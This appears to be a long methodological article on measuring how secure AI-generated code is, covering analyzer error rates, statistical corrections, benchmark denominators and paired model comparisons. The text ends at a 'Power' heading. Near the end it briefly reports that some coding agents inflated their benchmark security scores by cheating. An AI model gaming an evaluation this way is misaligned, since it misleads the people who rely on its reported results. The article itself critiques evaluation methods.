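If a detector has the same error rates for every model, it doesn't create a difference where none exists, and it keeps the models in the same order as long as its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. A statistically significant gap in flag rates is therefore still evidence of a real gap. A nonsignificant gap is only weak evidence that the models are equally secure, since a study that used Semgrep on 350 programs per model would usually miss a true difference of 10 percentage points.

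### Unequal errors can reverse a ranking

A weak detector shrinks the measured difference between two models so much that a small difference in its error rates can cancel or reverse it. In the example above, if Semgrep's false-alarm rate is about three points higher for model B than for model A, B's flag rate rises by about two points, because 70% of B's programs are secure. That is enough to erase A's apparent disadvantage. If the difference in false-alarm rates were slightly larger, B would appear less secure than A even though it is more secure.

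A table in the study of analyzer guidance by Lunghi and colleagues makes it possible to measure such differences on real code. For each model's working programs, it compares the flags from Semgrep and Bandit with a reference verdict: a model judge on the RiskyPy benchmark, real attacks on BaxBench and security tests on SecEvalPlus. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts and calculate the false-alarm rates:

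| Benchmark and model | Flagged | Insecure by the reference | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Se + Sp − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 89.6% | 45.5% | 94% | 86% | 0.08 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 76.8% | 58.0% | 81% | 71% | 0.10 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 34.3% | 41.0% | 32% | 36% | −0.03 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 37.3% | 61.2% | 41% | 31% | 0.11 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 3.5% | 62.0% | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |
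| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 5.4% | 81.1% | 5% | 6% | 0.00 |

On RiskyPy, the analyzers flag DeepSeek's programs more often than Qwen's, by 12.8 points, while the judge rates DeepSeek better by 12.5 points. If the analyzers had made errors on DeepSeek's code at the same rates as on Qwen's, they would have flagged 75.6% of DeepSeek's programs, 1.2 points below Qwen's rate. The other 14 points of DeepSeek's actual flag rate come from the analyzers' higher sensitivity and higher false-alarm rate on its code.

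Coding habits could explain part of this. One Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses computed at run time when they are made through the Python library urllib. When Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep during code generation, this rule interrupted 73 of DeepSeek's programs and none of Qwen's, although many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. A model could avoid the flag by making the same request through a different library, without its code being any more secure.

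The RiskyPy reference is itself imperfect, because its judge disagreed with each human expert about a quarter of the time. The published check gives no separate figures for each model. If the judge was stricter with Qwen's code than with DeepSeek's, part of the 12.5-point gap is an error too. Each model also answered only 73 tasks, three times each, so chance could explain some of the gap. If all three programs for a task always got the same verdict, the gap would have a margin of error of roughly ±17 points. The flags and the judge rank the models differently on these programs, but the data are weak evidence that DeepSeek writes more secure code in general.

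Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, one of two language models used as judges, scored it 12.7 points lower. Mistral Large's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared pair of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points). Using separate error rates for each model avoided this overconfident result but widened the interval to more than 100 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) for each model, and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. Even if the interval for the difference includes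 zero, that doesn't prove that the models can safely share error rates.

A shared correction also fails on RiskyPy. Correcting DeepSeek's flag rate with the error rates measured on Qwen gives (0.896 − 0.711)/0.099, or an estimated true rate of 187%. Researchers would notice that this is impossible, but a less extreme mismatch in error rates would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

### When the flags carry no information

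On BaxBench, the analyzers flagged 22 of the 68 DeepSeek applications that attacks broke and 35 of the 98 that survived. Their sensitivity was 32.4% and their false-alarm rate 35.7%, so a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than an unflagged one. The correction would divide by the difference between these two rates, about −0.03, and each extra point in the flag rate would lower the corrected rate by about 30 points.

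The negative sign of Se + Sp − 1 is probably due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.11 even if the repeated runs are counted as independent. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, when a detector is equally likely to flag true cases and non-cases, the estimator's denominator is zero and the flag rate contains no information about the true rate. Neither a formula nor scanning more programs can fix this. On BaxBench, the two models' flag rates differ by three points, while attacks succeeded against 41% of DeepSeek's working applications and 61% of Qwen's.

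### What a review of the flagged programs leaves out

Reviewing only the flagged programs measures the detector's precision. Multiplying precision by the flag rate gives the share of all programs with a confirmed flaw, which equals the detector's sensitivity times the true rate of flawed programs (Se × *p*). The review gives only this product, so it can't separate the true rate from the sensitivity.

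Suppose an analyzer flags 20% of a model's programs and reviewers confirm 90% of the flags, so 18% of the programs are confirmed vulnerable. The true rate also depends on how many vulnerable programs the analyzer missed, which can't be learned from reviewing the flags. The true rate is 20% if the analyzer catches 90% of vulnerable programs, but 53% if it catches 34%, as CodeQL did in the 1,080-program study.

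Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so researchers know little about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the people who test positive makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

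Precision measured on one model's code also doesn't apply to another's, because it depends on the true rate of vulnerable programs, as the formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* show. With Semgrep's error rates from above, precision is 52% when 39% of programs are vulnerable but 16% when 10% are. A detector could therefore have lower precision on one model's code simply because that model writes more secure code.

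### Labelling a sample from both groups

A better audit includes programs that the detector did not flag. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling, which applies an easy measurement to every item and a more laborious one to a random subset. The researchers run the detector on every program, then for each model draw one random sample of flagged programs and another of unflagged programs. Reviewers label every sampled program without knowing which model wrote it or whether the detector flagged it.

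Let *a* be the share of labelled flagged programs that are vulnerable, and *b* the same share for unflagged programs. The estimated true rate is

*p* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

With *N* programs in total, *m*(f) labelled flagged programs and *m*(u) labelled unflagged ones, its standard error is

SE = √[*q*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*(f) + (1 − *q*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*(u) + *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)²/*N*]

In this invented example, each model writes one program for each of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers label 200 programs per model:

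| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs, of 1,000 | 300 | 400 |
| Vulnerable, of 100 labelled flagged programs | 80 | 60 |
| Vulnerable, of 100 labelled unflagged programs | 30 | 10 |
| Confirmed flags, as a share of all programs | 24% | 24% |
| Estimated true rate | 45% | 30% |
| 95% interval | 38–52% | 25–35% |

The estimated share of vulnerable programs for model A is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, with a standard error of √(0.000144 + 0.001029 + 0.000053), or 3.5 points. A looks 10 points more secure than B by flag rate, and the two would tie if only flagged programs were reviewed. By the full audit's estimate, A is 15 points less secure than B. The 95% interval for that difference is 6 to 24 points if the two sets of programs are treated as independent.

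Correcting the flag rate gives the same estimate. For model A, the detector flags 30% of programs. Subtracting 6 points for false alarms and adding 21 for missed flaws gives 30 − 6 + 21 = 45%. Prediction-powered inference uses this idea to combine a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method's confidence intervals are valid without assuming anything about the predictions' accuracy. Survey statisticians have known the calculation as the difference estimator since 1976, according to *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026).

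Valid intervals can still be wide. If the predictions are poor, the original method can give wider intervals than the hand labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of labels, the weighted average of *a* and *b* is as precise as the best version of that method in large samples. In the paper's simulations with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about 10 times as wide as those from the weighted average.

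Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the labelled programs have a different true rate from the new ones, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This advantage could let researchers reuse an old set of labels. But assuming they stay the same is rarely safe for static analyzers, because their sensitivity varies so much between sets of tasks.

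### How many labels, and where

A weak detector contributes little to the audit. If the reviewers of model A had ignored the flags and labelled 200 programs at random, the margin would have been ±6.9 points, the same as in the example. Labelling about 55 flagged and 145 unflagged programs would have reduced it to ±6.3, because unflagged programs are the larger group and their labels vary more. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a more accurate detector. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before its corrected verdicts can be more precise than the same number of hand labels used directly. None of the seven model judges they tested on people's votes for chatbot answers was accurate enough.

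Very rare misses are also hard to estimate precisely. If 2 of 100 labelled unflagged programs are vulnerable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The usual standard error formula is unreliable with such small counts, and the PSA paper warns that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Researchers then need to label more unflagged programs.

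When a study has several programs per task, the interval also has to account for the similarity between programs written for the same task. One method is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random with replacement and recalculates the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it when correcting the results of an automatic classifier that compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers, randomly varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in those two values, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A code security study could draw tasks instead of papers and recalculate the weighted average of *a* and *b* in each round.

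### Scoring a method with its own analyzer

Unequal detector error is especially likely in circular evaluation, where an analyzer helps produce the code that it later scores. Suppose a method rewrites each program until Bandit finds nothing. Bandit's flag rate for the finished programs is then zero, regardless of how many are vulnerable. The method has reduced Bandit's sensitivity on these programs to zero, but it may not have reduced the number of flaws.

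Lunghi and colleagues measured the effect with four methods that feed an analyzer's alerts back to the model. Two are versions of FDSP, one using Bandit and the other Semgrep, that repeatedly prompt the model to repair a finished program until the alerts stop. The other two, Comment and Steering, stop the model when Semgrep raises an alert, delete the flagged code and let the model continue with a warning. The team tested each method on three models with the RiskyPy tasks and compared each of the 12 combinations with the same model working without guidance.

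All 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain in the share of tasks with a working program that the analyzers didn't flag. The gains ranged from 12 to 48 points and averaged 30. When the model judge decided which working programs were secure, only two comparisons showed a significant gain, both with DeepSeek (13.7 points for FDSP with Bandit and 11.9 for Steering). The average change was 0.4 points, and seven changes were negative. With 73 tasks, the study could have missed moderate gains, such as the 9.1 points for FDSP with Semgrep on DeepSeek. But the small number of tasks can't explain why the same programs showed an average gain of 30 points by the analyzers' verdicts and almost none by the judge's.

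Scoring with a second analyzer only partly solves the problem. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, such as `eval` and unsafe ways of running system commands, so code that triggers no alerts in one tool tends to trigger none in the other.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested PromSec, the prompt-rewriting method, which uses Bandit to decide when to stop. PromSec's developers had also used Bandit to score its Python programs. In the new tests, Bandit rated 80.7% of PromSec's programs secure, but only 13.3% passed tests of both function and security. Much of the gap comes from the 60% of programs that did not work, but only a third of the working ones were secure. Using Bandit both to guide the method and to score it may have contributed to the gap, but other causes are possible, because SVEN, which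 steers the model with trained settings instead of Bandit's alerts, had a similar gap. Bandit rated 61.2% of SVEN's programs secure, and 5.8% passed the tests.

Circularity can also enter through training data. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) used CodeQL both to check the secure examples in its training data and to score the resulting code. As a safeguard, the study also inspected every generated program by hand, including those CodeQL had not flagged. A larger study can get much of the same protection by hand-labeling a random sample of flagged and unflagged programs, as long as it samples separately from the code written with the new method and the code written without it.

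## Programs that do not work, and tests that attack the code

A static analyzer flags code that matches dangerous patterns, so it passes an empty function and can pass a program that crashes on its first line. A study that counts every unflagged program as secure therefore favours weak models, whose programs often fail. It also favours security methods that remove a flaw by deleting the feature that contained it.

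### How broken code earns a high score

In one example, Dai and colleagues asked a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, for a function that creates a list of files with a random number in each. They did this with and without CodeGuard+, a method that favours secure code by changing how the model picks each token. Without CodeGuard+, the model's function passed every unit test but used outside input in file paths without checking it, which could let an attacker reach folders that should be off limits. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import statements and the line that declares the function, so the code had no vulnerability but also did nothing.

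Broken programs can also appear secure when researchers attack running code instead of scanning it. Lunghi and colleagues tried FDSP, the alert-driven repair method, on web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Without FDSP, 66% of the applications worked and attacks succeeded against 32%. With the Bandit version of FDSP, no attack succeeded, but only 2% of the applications worked. The repairs had changed the network address the server listens on, so neither users nor attackers could reach it.

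Developers of security methods often check that a model can still program, but on different tasks from those they use to measure security. SafeCoder trains a model on secure code. In its developers' tests, CodeLlama-7B wrote much more secure code on security tasks and did as well as before on ordinary programming tasks. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, tested whether programs worked and whether they were secure on the same tasks. With SafeCoder, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and passed the security tests fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether, which ordinary programming tasks rarely require.

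### Testing what a program does

The CWEval benchmark has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 weaknesses. Each task specifies a function's inputs and outputs, and comes with one set of tests for whether the code works and another for whether it is secure. The security tests run the code and check the outcome, however the model wrote it. They can check whether a function finishes within a time limit on malicious input, whether a C program accesses memory out of bounds, or whether an SQL injection has altered the data. For a function that checks redirect addresses, a test can supply a malicious address and check whether the function accepts it.

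Peng, Cui and colleagues also wrote at least two reference solutions for every task. One works but fails a security test, and another passes every test, which shows that a programmer could introduce the vulnerability but could also avoid it. Tests built on analyzers often lack such a check. When the researchers re-examined the 1,916 vulnerable code samples in Meta's CyberSecEval, the benchmark's own analyzer still flagged only 562. Most of the rest were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies, which were hard for the analyzer to process.

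*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a service with registration and login, with 14 web frameworks. The model receives a specification of the requests the application must answer. The researchers start the application in an isolated container, run functional tests, and then run exploits written by security experts, any one of which proves the application insecure if it succeeds.

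In the first results, from 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 60% of the tasks. On average, Vero and colleagues could exploit more than half of the correct programs that each model wrote. Scores have since risen. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a published result for Claude Opus 4.5 in which 56.1% of applications worked and withstood every exploit, rising to 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses that the exploits target. In Farinha's own runs from October 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 working as a coding agent, 16 of 28 applications (57%) met both conditions in one Python framework and 18 of 28 (64%) did in another. With only 28 tasks, each of these two percentages has a margin of error of about 18 points. Farinha's runs also exclude the less popular frameworks, where models do worse.

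### What a failed attack shows

A failed exploit shows only that one particular attack did not work. BaxBench runs one to four security tests per scenario and covers 13 weaknesses in total. CWEval tests for a single vulnerability in each task, as *MACGen* (2026) points out. An application can therefore pass every security test and still have an unprotected administrator page that no test checks. A successful exploit does prove that a flaw exists, so if the tests are sound, the share of programs that are vulnerable is at least as high as the share the tests break.

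An attack can also fail because it never reached the code it was meant to test. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 28 scenarios with and without a list of security requirements. With the requirements, the number of applications with at least one security test that ended without a result rose from 5 to 10, often because the application rejected inputs that the exploits needed. In one scenario, both the functional test and an exploit log in with an extra field that the specification does not mention. The stricter code rejected the login, so it failed the functional test and the exploit never ran.

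Functional tests can reject sound programs too. Six applications that had worked without the security requirements failed because of them. Two had ordinary programming errors, and the other four were stricter than the task demanded. One of these required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Farinha wrote the security manual from which the requirements came and was the only person to classify the failures, so another reviewer might classify them differently. But in any study, if the test inputs are unrealistic, programs can fail because of the very precautions the study is meant to measure.

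The number of tests also affects the score. In Farinha's second experiment, on 59 tasks from *DualGauge*, the model's programs passed 77% of the individual security tests, but only 44% of the programs passed all of theirs. Each task had about six security tests, and a program had to pass every one. This may be one reason joint scores on DualGauge are so low. GPT-5, at medium effort, passed 45% of its tasks on function alone but only 6% on function and security together. A benchmark with one exploit per task would probably give the same model a higher score.

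### Function and security in one number

The functional-and-secure rate is the share of all tasks for which the program passes both the functional and the security tests. An empty program counts as a failure, so deleting code can't raise the rate.

Studies that generate several programs per task often report secure-pass@*k*, which CWEval calls func-sec@*k*. It is the chance that at least one of *k* programs for a task is both functional and secure. If the researchers generate *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass all tests, the estimate for that task is

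secure-pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* programs contains none of the good ones. The study then averages over tasks.

With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the functional-and-secure rate. Larger values of *k* can give much higher scores. If 3 of 10 programs pass all tests, secure-pass@1 is 30%, but secure-pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. On CWEval, GPT-4o scored 50% with one program and 71% with the best of 50. A programmer can find a working program by running several, but choosing a secure one requires a reliable security test, which most users don't have. Secure-pass@1 is therefore the better guide to what a user will get. Larger values of *k* show what a model could achieve if a perfect reviewer chose among its programs.

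Dai and colleagues consider the all-or-nothing rule too strict because a program that fails one test out of ten may need only a small repair. Their alternative, SAFE@*k*, gives each program without a detected vulnerability a score of (e^*s* − 1)/(e − 1), where *s* is the share of unit tests it passes, and averages the scores of *k* programs. A program that passes half its tests gets 0.38, and one that passes none gets 0. However, partial credit can go to a program that has no vulnerabilities only because its risky part, such as the code that writes to a file, is unfinished.

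### Three denominators

The results of Lunghi and colleagues on 84 Python tasks from BaxBench show how much the choice of denominator matters. The first, second and last rows of the table are published rates, and the others follow from the published percentages:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successfully attacked, of all tasks | 26.2% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
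| Working, of all tasks | 14.3% | 26.6% | 65.9% |
| Successfully attacked, of applications that did not work | 19% | 23% | 15% |
| Successfully attacked, of working applications | 67% | 61% | 41% |
| Working but successfully attacked, of all tasks | 9.5% | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| Working and not successfully attacked, of all tasks | 4.8% | 10.3% | 38.9% |

DeepSeek has the lowest rate among working applications, and it also has the best functional-and-secure rate in the last row, by a wide margin. The order is reversed in the first row, where the smallest model appears to be the most secure. But that model wrote a working application for only one task in seven, and attacks succeed much less often against broken applications. Its 67% rate among working applications is very imprecise because it represents 8 of only 12 applications.

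The rate of successful attacks over all tasks is hard to interpret, because it falls both when a model writes safer code and when it writes more broken code. The share of working applications that attackers can break into is more useful. Peng, Cui and colleagues argue that programmers easily notice and discard code that doesn't work, while a vulnerability in working code often goes unnoticed. Someone who keeps asking until the application works therefore has a 41% risk of getting one that attackers can break into with DeepSeek, and a 61% risk with Qwen2.5-72B.

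A company might instead ask how many exploitable applications it will get per 100 requests if nobody retries. DeepSeek is the worst of the three by that measure, with 27, because it delivers the most applications in total.

The functional-and-secure rate is the share of programs that work multiplied by the share of working programs that are secure. For DeepSeek, this is 0.659 × 0.590 = 0.389. Its rate is 3.8 times that of Qwen2.5-72B because its share of working programs is 2.5 times as high and the share of those that are secure is 1.5 times as high. Someone who read only the joint rate could conclude that DeepSeek is much better at security, when more of the difference comes from writing programs that work. If a study publishes how many programs worked and withstood the attacks, how many worked but did not withstand them, and how many did not work, readers can calculate every rate in the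 table except those that involve attacks on broken programs.

### The trouble with counting only working programs

Each model fails on different tasks, so a rate among working programs compares models on different tasks. Suppose that a test has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and that hard tasks offer more opportunities for security mistakes (the numbers are invented):

| | Weak model | Strong model |
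|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: vulnerable, of working | 12 of 40 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Hard tasks: vulnerable, of working | None worked | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All working programs: vulnerable | 12 of 40 (30%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Functional and secure, of 100 tasks | 28% | 60% |

The strong model is safer on the easy tasks, the only ones both models can solve. It looks worse overall because it also solved hard tasks. If more difficult applications are also harder to secure, this selection would have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage in the BaxBench comparison, so its measured lead among working applications may understate its real lead.

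Counting only working programs also affects comparisons between two versions of the same model. In the CWEval test of SafeCoder, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 45% to 48%, although the number of programs that were both working and secure fell by about half. In Farinha's experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the security requirements raised the share of working applications without a successful exploit from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), mostly because fewer applications worked. Over all 28 tasks, the share of applications that were both working and secure rose from 61% to 64%.

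Researchers can limit the comparison to tasks on which both models produced a working program. That removes the difference in tasks, but the result applies only to tasks the weaker model can solve.

### Unparsable programs and duplicates

Some studies divide by the number of valid programs, usually those that a tool can parse or compile, rather than by all tasks or only the working programs. This keeps files that an analyzer couldn't read from being counted as secure. Lunghi and colleagues discarded unparsable candidates in the FDSP repair loop because an analyzer reports nothing on them. But validity is a low standard that even the empty function from CodeGuard+ would meet.

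Counting failed generations in the denominator can also distort a result. When Tessa and colleagues reworded a set of prompts as informal questions from a novice, the share of SafeCoder's expected programs that CodeQL rated secure fell from 65% to 37%. Most of the fall came from missing output, because the model produced code for only 46% of the expected programs, down from 73%. Among the programs it did write, the share rated secure fell from 88% to 82%. A study should therefore report missing, unparsable and insecure programs separately.

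The testing software can also cause failures. After Farinha added security requirements to the DualGauge tasks, 22 of the 59 programs failed to start because the benchmark had inserted a line in the wrong place. When Farinha repaired the benchmark, the number of programs that passed every functional and security test rose from 11 to 18. Without the security requirements, 12 had passed. The number that passed all the security tests rose only from 44 to 46, because the model that judged security had been passing programs that never ran.

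Removing duplicate programs changes what the vulnerability rate measures. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task, eight of them identical and secure, and two others that differ from each other and are vulnerable. A user's chance of getting a vulnerable program is 20%. After removing duplicates, the rate is two out of three, or 67%. If the repeated program were vulnerable and the other two secure, the rate would fall from 80% to 33%. The effect is larger at low temperatures, where models produce more duplicates. Duplicates should stay in the count if the study estimates how often users get vulnerable code. Researchers can still save work by testing each distinct program once and counting the result once for each copy.

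### Tessa and colleagues on three security methods

In January 2026 Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. They report that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times and that 37 to 60% of "secure" outputs do not work. Both findings are right in direction, but the figures need some interpretation.

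| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated secure by CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Rated secure by GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Did not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passed the unit tests for function and security | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Secure and functional by the "consensus" of all detectors | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

Dividing the first row by the fourth gives the range of 7 to 21. This ratio compares programs without a CodeQL alert to programs that work and are secure, so it combines two errors. If CodeQL passes working and broken programs at the same rate, broken programs account for a factor of 2 to 2.5. The remaining factor, from 3 for PromSec to 11 for SafeCoder, comes from working programs that passed CodeQL but failed the security tests. The split is approximate because the paper's "insecure" category may include some programs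 that ran but gave wrong answers.

The 37 to 60% is a share of all expected programs, not of the "secure" ones. Based on the table, roughly 44 to 69% of the programs that CodeQL rated secure did not work, depending on the method and on how many of CodeQL's alerts were on broken programs. The original claim was therefore too low, if anything. Some of these programs were nearly usable, though. In one case, PromSec's code generated an encryption key correctly but was written as a script instead of the requested function, so the tests could not find the function.

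The last row should count only programs that passed CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests, so it can't be higher than the unit-test pass rate in the row above. But it is higher for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it is within 0.1 points of the GPT-4o pass rate, which suggests that the published figures left out the unit tests and mostly reflect GPT-4o's classifications.

Even with correct figures, requiring every detector to pass a program introduces a bias, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a secure program. If three detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of secure programs, independently of each other, the rule would reject 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. The strictest detector has the most influence. GPT-4o rejected about 91% of the programs that SVEN produced, so the other detectors could change the result for only the remaining 9% or so. A program that passes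 every detector is more likely to be secure, but the measured security rate depends on how many detectors the researchers used and how strict they were.

The rule also affects the findings on reworded prompts. Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in each prompt, either as a novice's question or with the security advice reversed, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". They report that secure-and-functional rates fell to between 3% and 17%, but these are consensus figures. The unit-test rates were between 1.3% and 4.8%. With reversed advice, the consensus rate for SVEN rose from 7.0% to 9.3%, while the unit-test rate fell from 5.8% to 1.3%.

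For PromSec, the analyzer's rating and the test results moved in opposite directions:

| Prompts | Rated secure by CodeQL | Did not work | Passed the unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| Security advice reversed | 99.4% | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| Reworded as a novice's question | 99.6% | 76.0% | 4.8% |

The reversed advice is a harsh test, since a model that omits a check may just be following instructions. The novice's question is closer to ordinary use. All three methods used models from 2022 and 2023, so the low rates are weak evidence about current models, but the same scoring error can occur with any model.

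### The 200-task study of July 2026

Newer models fail less often, so the choice of denominator matters less. In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) on 200 tasks from two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. In SusVibes, a coding agent has to add a feature to a real open-source project at a point where the project once had a vulnerability. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83 to 95% of the tasks, but only 24 to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task targeted.

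Checkmarx initiated and paid for the study. *The Weather Report*, Checkmarx's summary page, states that Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. Checkmarx sells tools for finding flaws in code, so it benefits from the finding that AI-written code needs review.

The summary page also uses a different denominator, stating that 24 to 36% of the working code is secure. If that is right, the functional-and-secure rate would be between 20% and 34%. The difference is modest because most of the programs worked. For a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the same change of denominator would turn a rate of 33% into 5%.

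Kabanov also tested ways to improve the results. A general instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring the models to list possible threats before coding raised the functional-and-secure rate to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, with four to five times the computation.

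Other results on SusVibes are similar. Zhao (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent's solutions were correct on 57% of tasks and both correct and secure on 11.8%, and that 79.3% of the correct solutions were insecure. The last two figures are the same result with different denominators, since 1 − 11.8/57 = 79.3%. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on these tasks. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra solved 82.1% of the tasks and solved 34.1% securely, compared with 87.2% and 36.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

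Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* also used the wrong denominator. It gave a secure rate of 22.9% and concluded that about 77% of the working solutions were vulnerable. But the 22.9% was a share of all tasks, and 91.1% of the solutions worked, so about 75% of the working solutions were vulnerable. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* later listed the same combination of agent and model at 79.9% working and 18.4% secure.

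Tests of outcomes need checking, just as analyzers do. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* describes a re-evaluation that found false positives and false negatives in the company's security scores. The re-evaluation also found that some agents had inflated their scores by cheating.

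## Comparing two models or conditions on few tasks

For *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) gave six models the same 89 programming tasks, none of which mentioned security, and collected one program per model for each task. Five static analyzers scanned the programs, and Cankurt, who reviews security tools, checked the findings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 17 vulnerable programs (19.1%). Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick tied for last, with 26 each (29.2%). Cankurt concluded that the choice of model has "a measurable effect on code security".

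The gap between 17 and 26 programs is 10.1 percentage points. All six models answered the same tasks, which a paired comparison takes into account. An unpaired comparison, which treats the two models' tasks as unrelated, gives a standard error of 6.4 points, a 95% interval from about −2 to 23 points, and a p-value of about 0.11. By that calculation, GPT-5.2 could be slightly worse than the models in last place or far better.

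### Counting the tasks where two models differ

Some tasks lead almost any model to write vulnerable code, and others offer few chances to make a mistake. Such tasks raise or lower both models' scores together, so they don't help distinguish the models. A paired comparison therefore matches the models' results task by task and uses the tasks where only one model's program is vulnerable.

McNemar's test uses only those cases. Let *b* be the number of tasks where only model A's program is vulnerable, and *c* the number where only model B's is. If the two models have the same true rate, each of these tasks is equally likely to go against either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance that *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result. With *n* tasks in total, the estimated difference is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is

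SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*] / *n*

Cankurt's article gives each model's total but not its result on each task. The totals show that *c* − *b* is 9, but the p-value also depends on how many tasks tripped up both models:

| Tasks where both programs were vulnerable | Only GPT-5.2's | Only the other model's | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 26 | 0.22 | −4 to 24 points |
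| 5 | 12 | 21 | 0.16 | −2 to 23 |
| 10 | 7 | 16 | 0.09 | 0 to 20 |
| 13 | 4 | 13 | 0.05 | 1 to 19 |
| 17 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 | 4 to 16 |

By chance alone, the two models would both fail five tasks, and with that overlap a paired test has no advantage over an unpaired one. The p-value drops just below 0.05 if the other model also failed at least 13 of the 17 tasks that GPT-5.2 failed.

A large overlap is plausible. In the experiment by Peng, Wang and Zhu, all five models had the same outcome on 65.5% of the tasks. On each remaining task, the models split either four to one or three to two, so the average pair disagreed on 14 to 21% of all tasks. At that rate, GPT-5.2 and its rival would disagree on 12 to 18 of Cankurt's tasks, and with a gap of nine, most of the possible p-values would be below 0.05. This is only a hint, because Peng and colleagues used different tasks and a model as the judge.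 Cankurt published the classification of every finding, so anyone could count the overlap. The count would still not settle the matter, because GPT-5.2 and its rival had the most extreme results of six models, and the largest gap among six models tends to be bigger by chance than the gap between two picked in advance.

### Power

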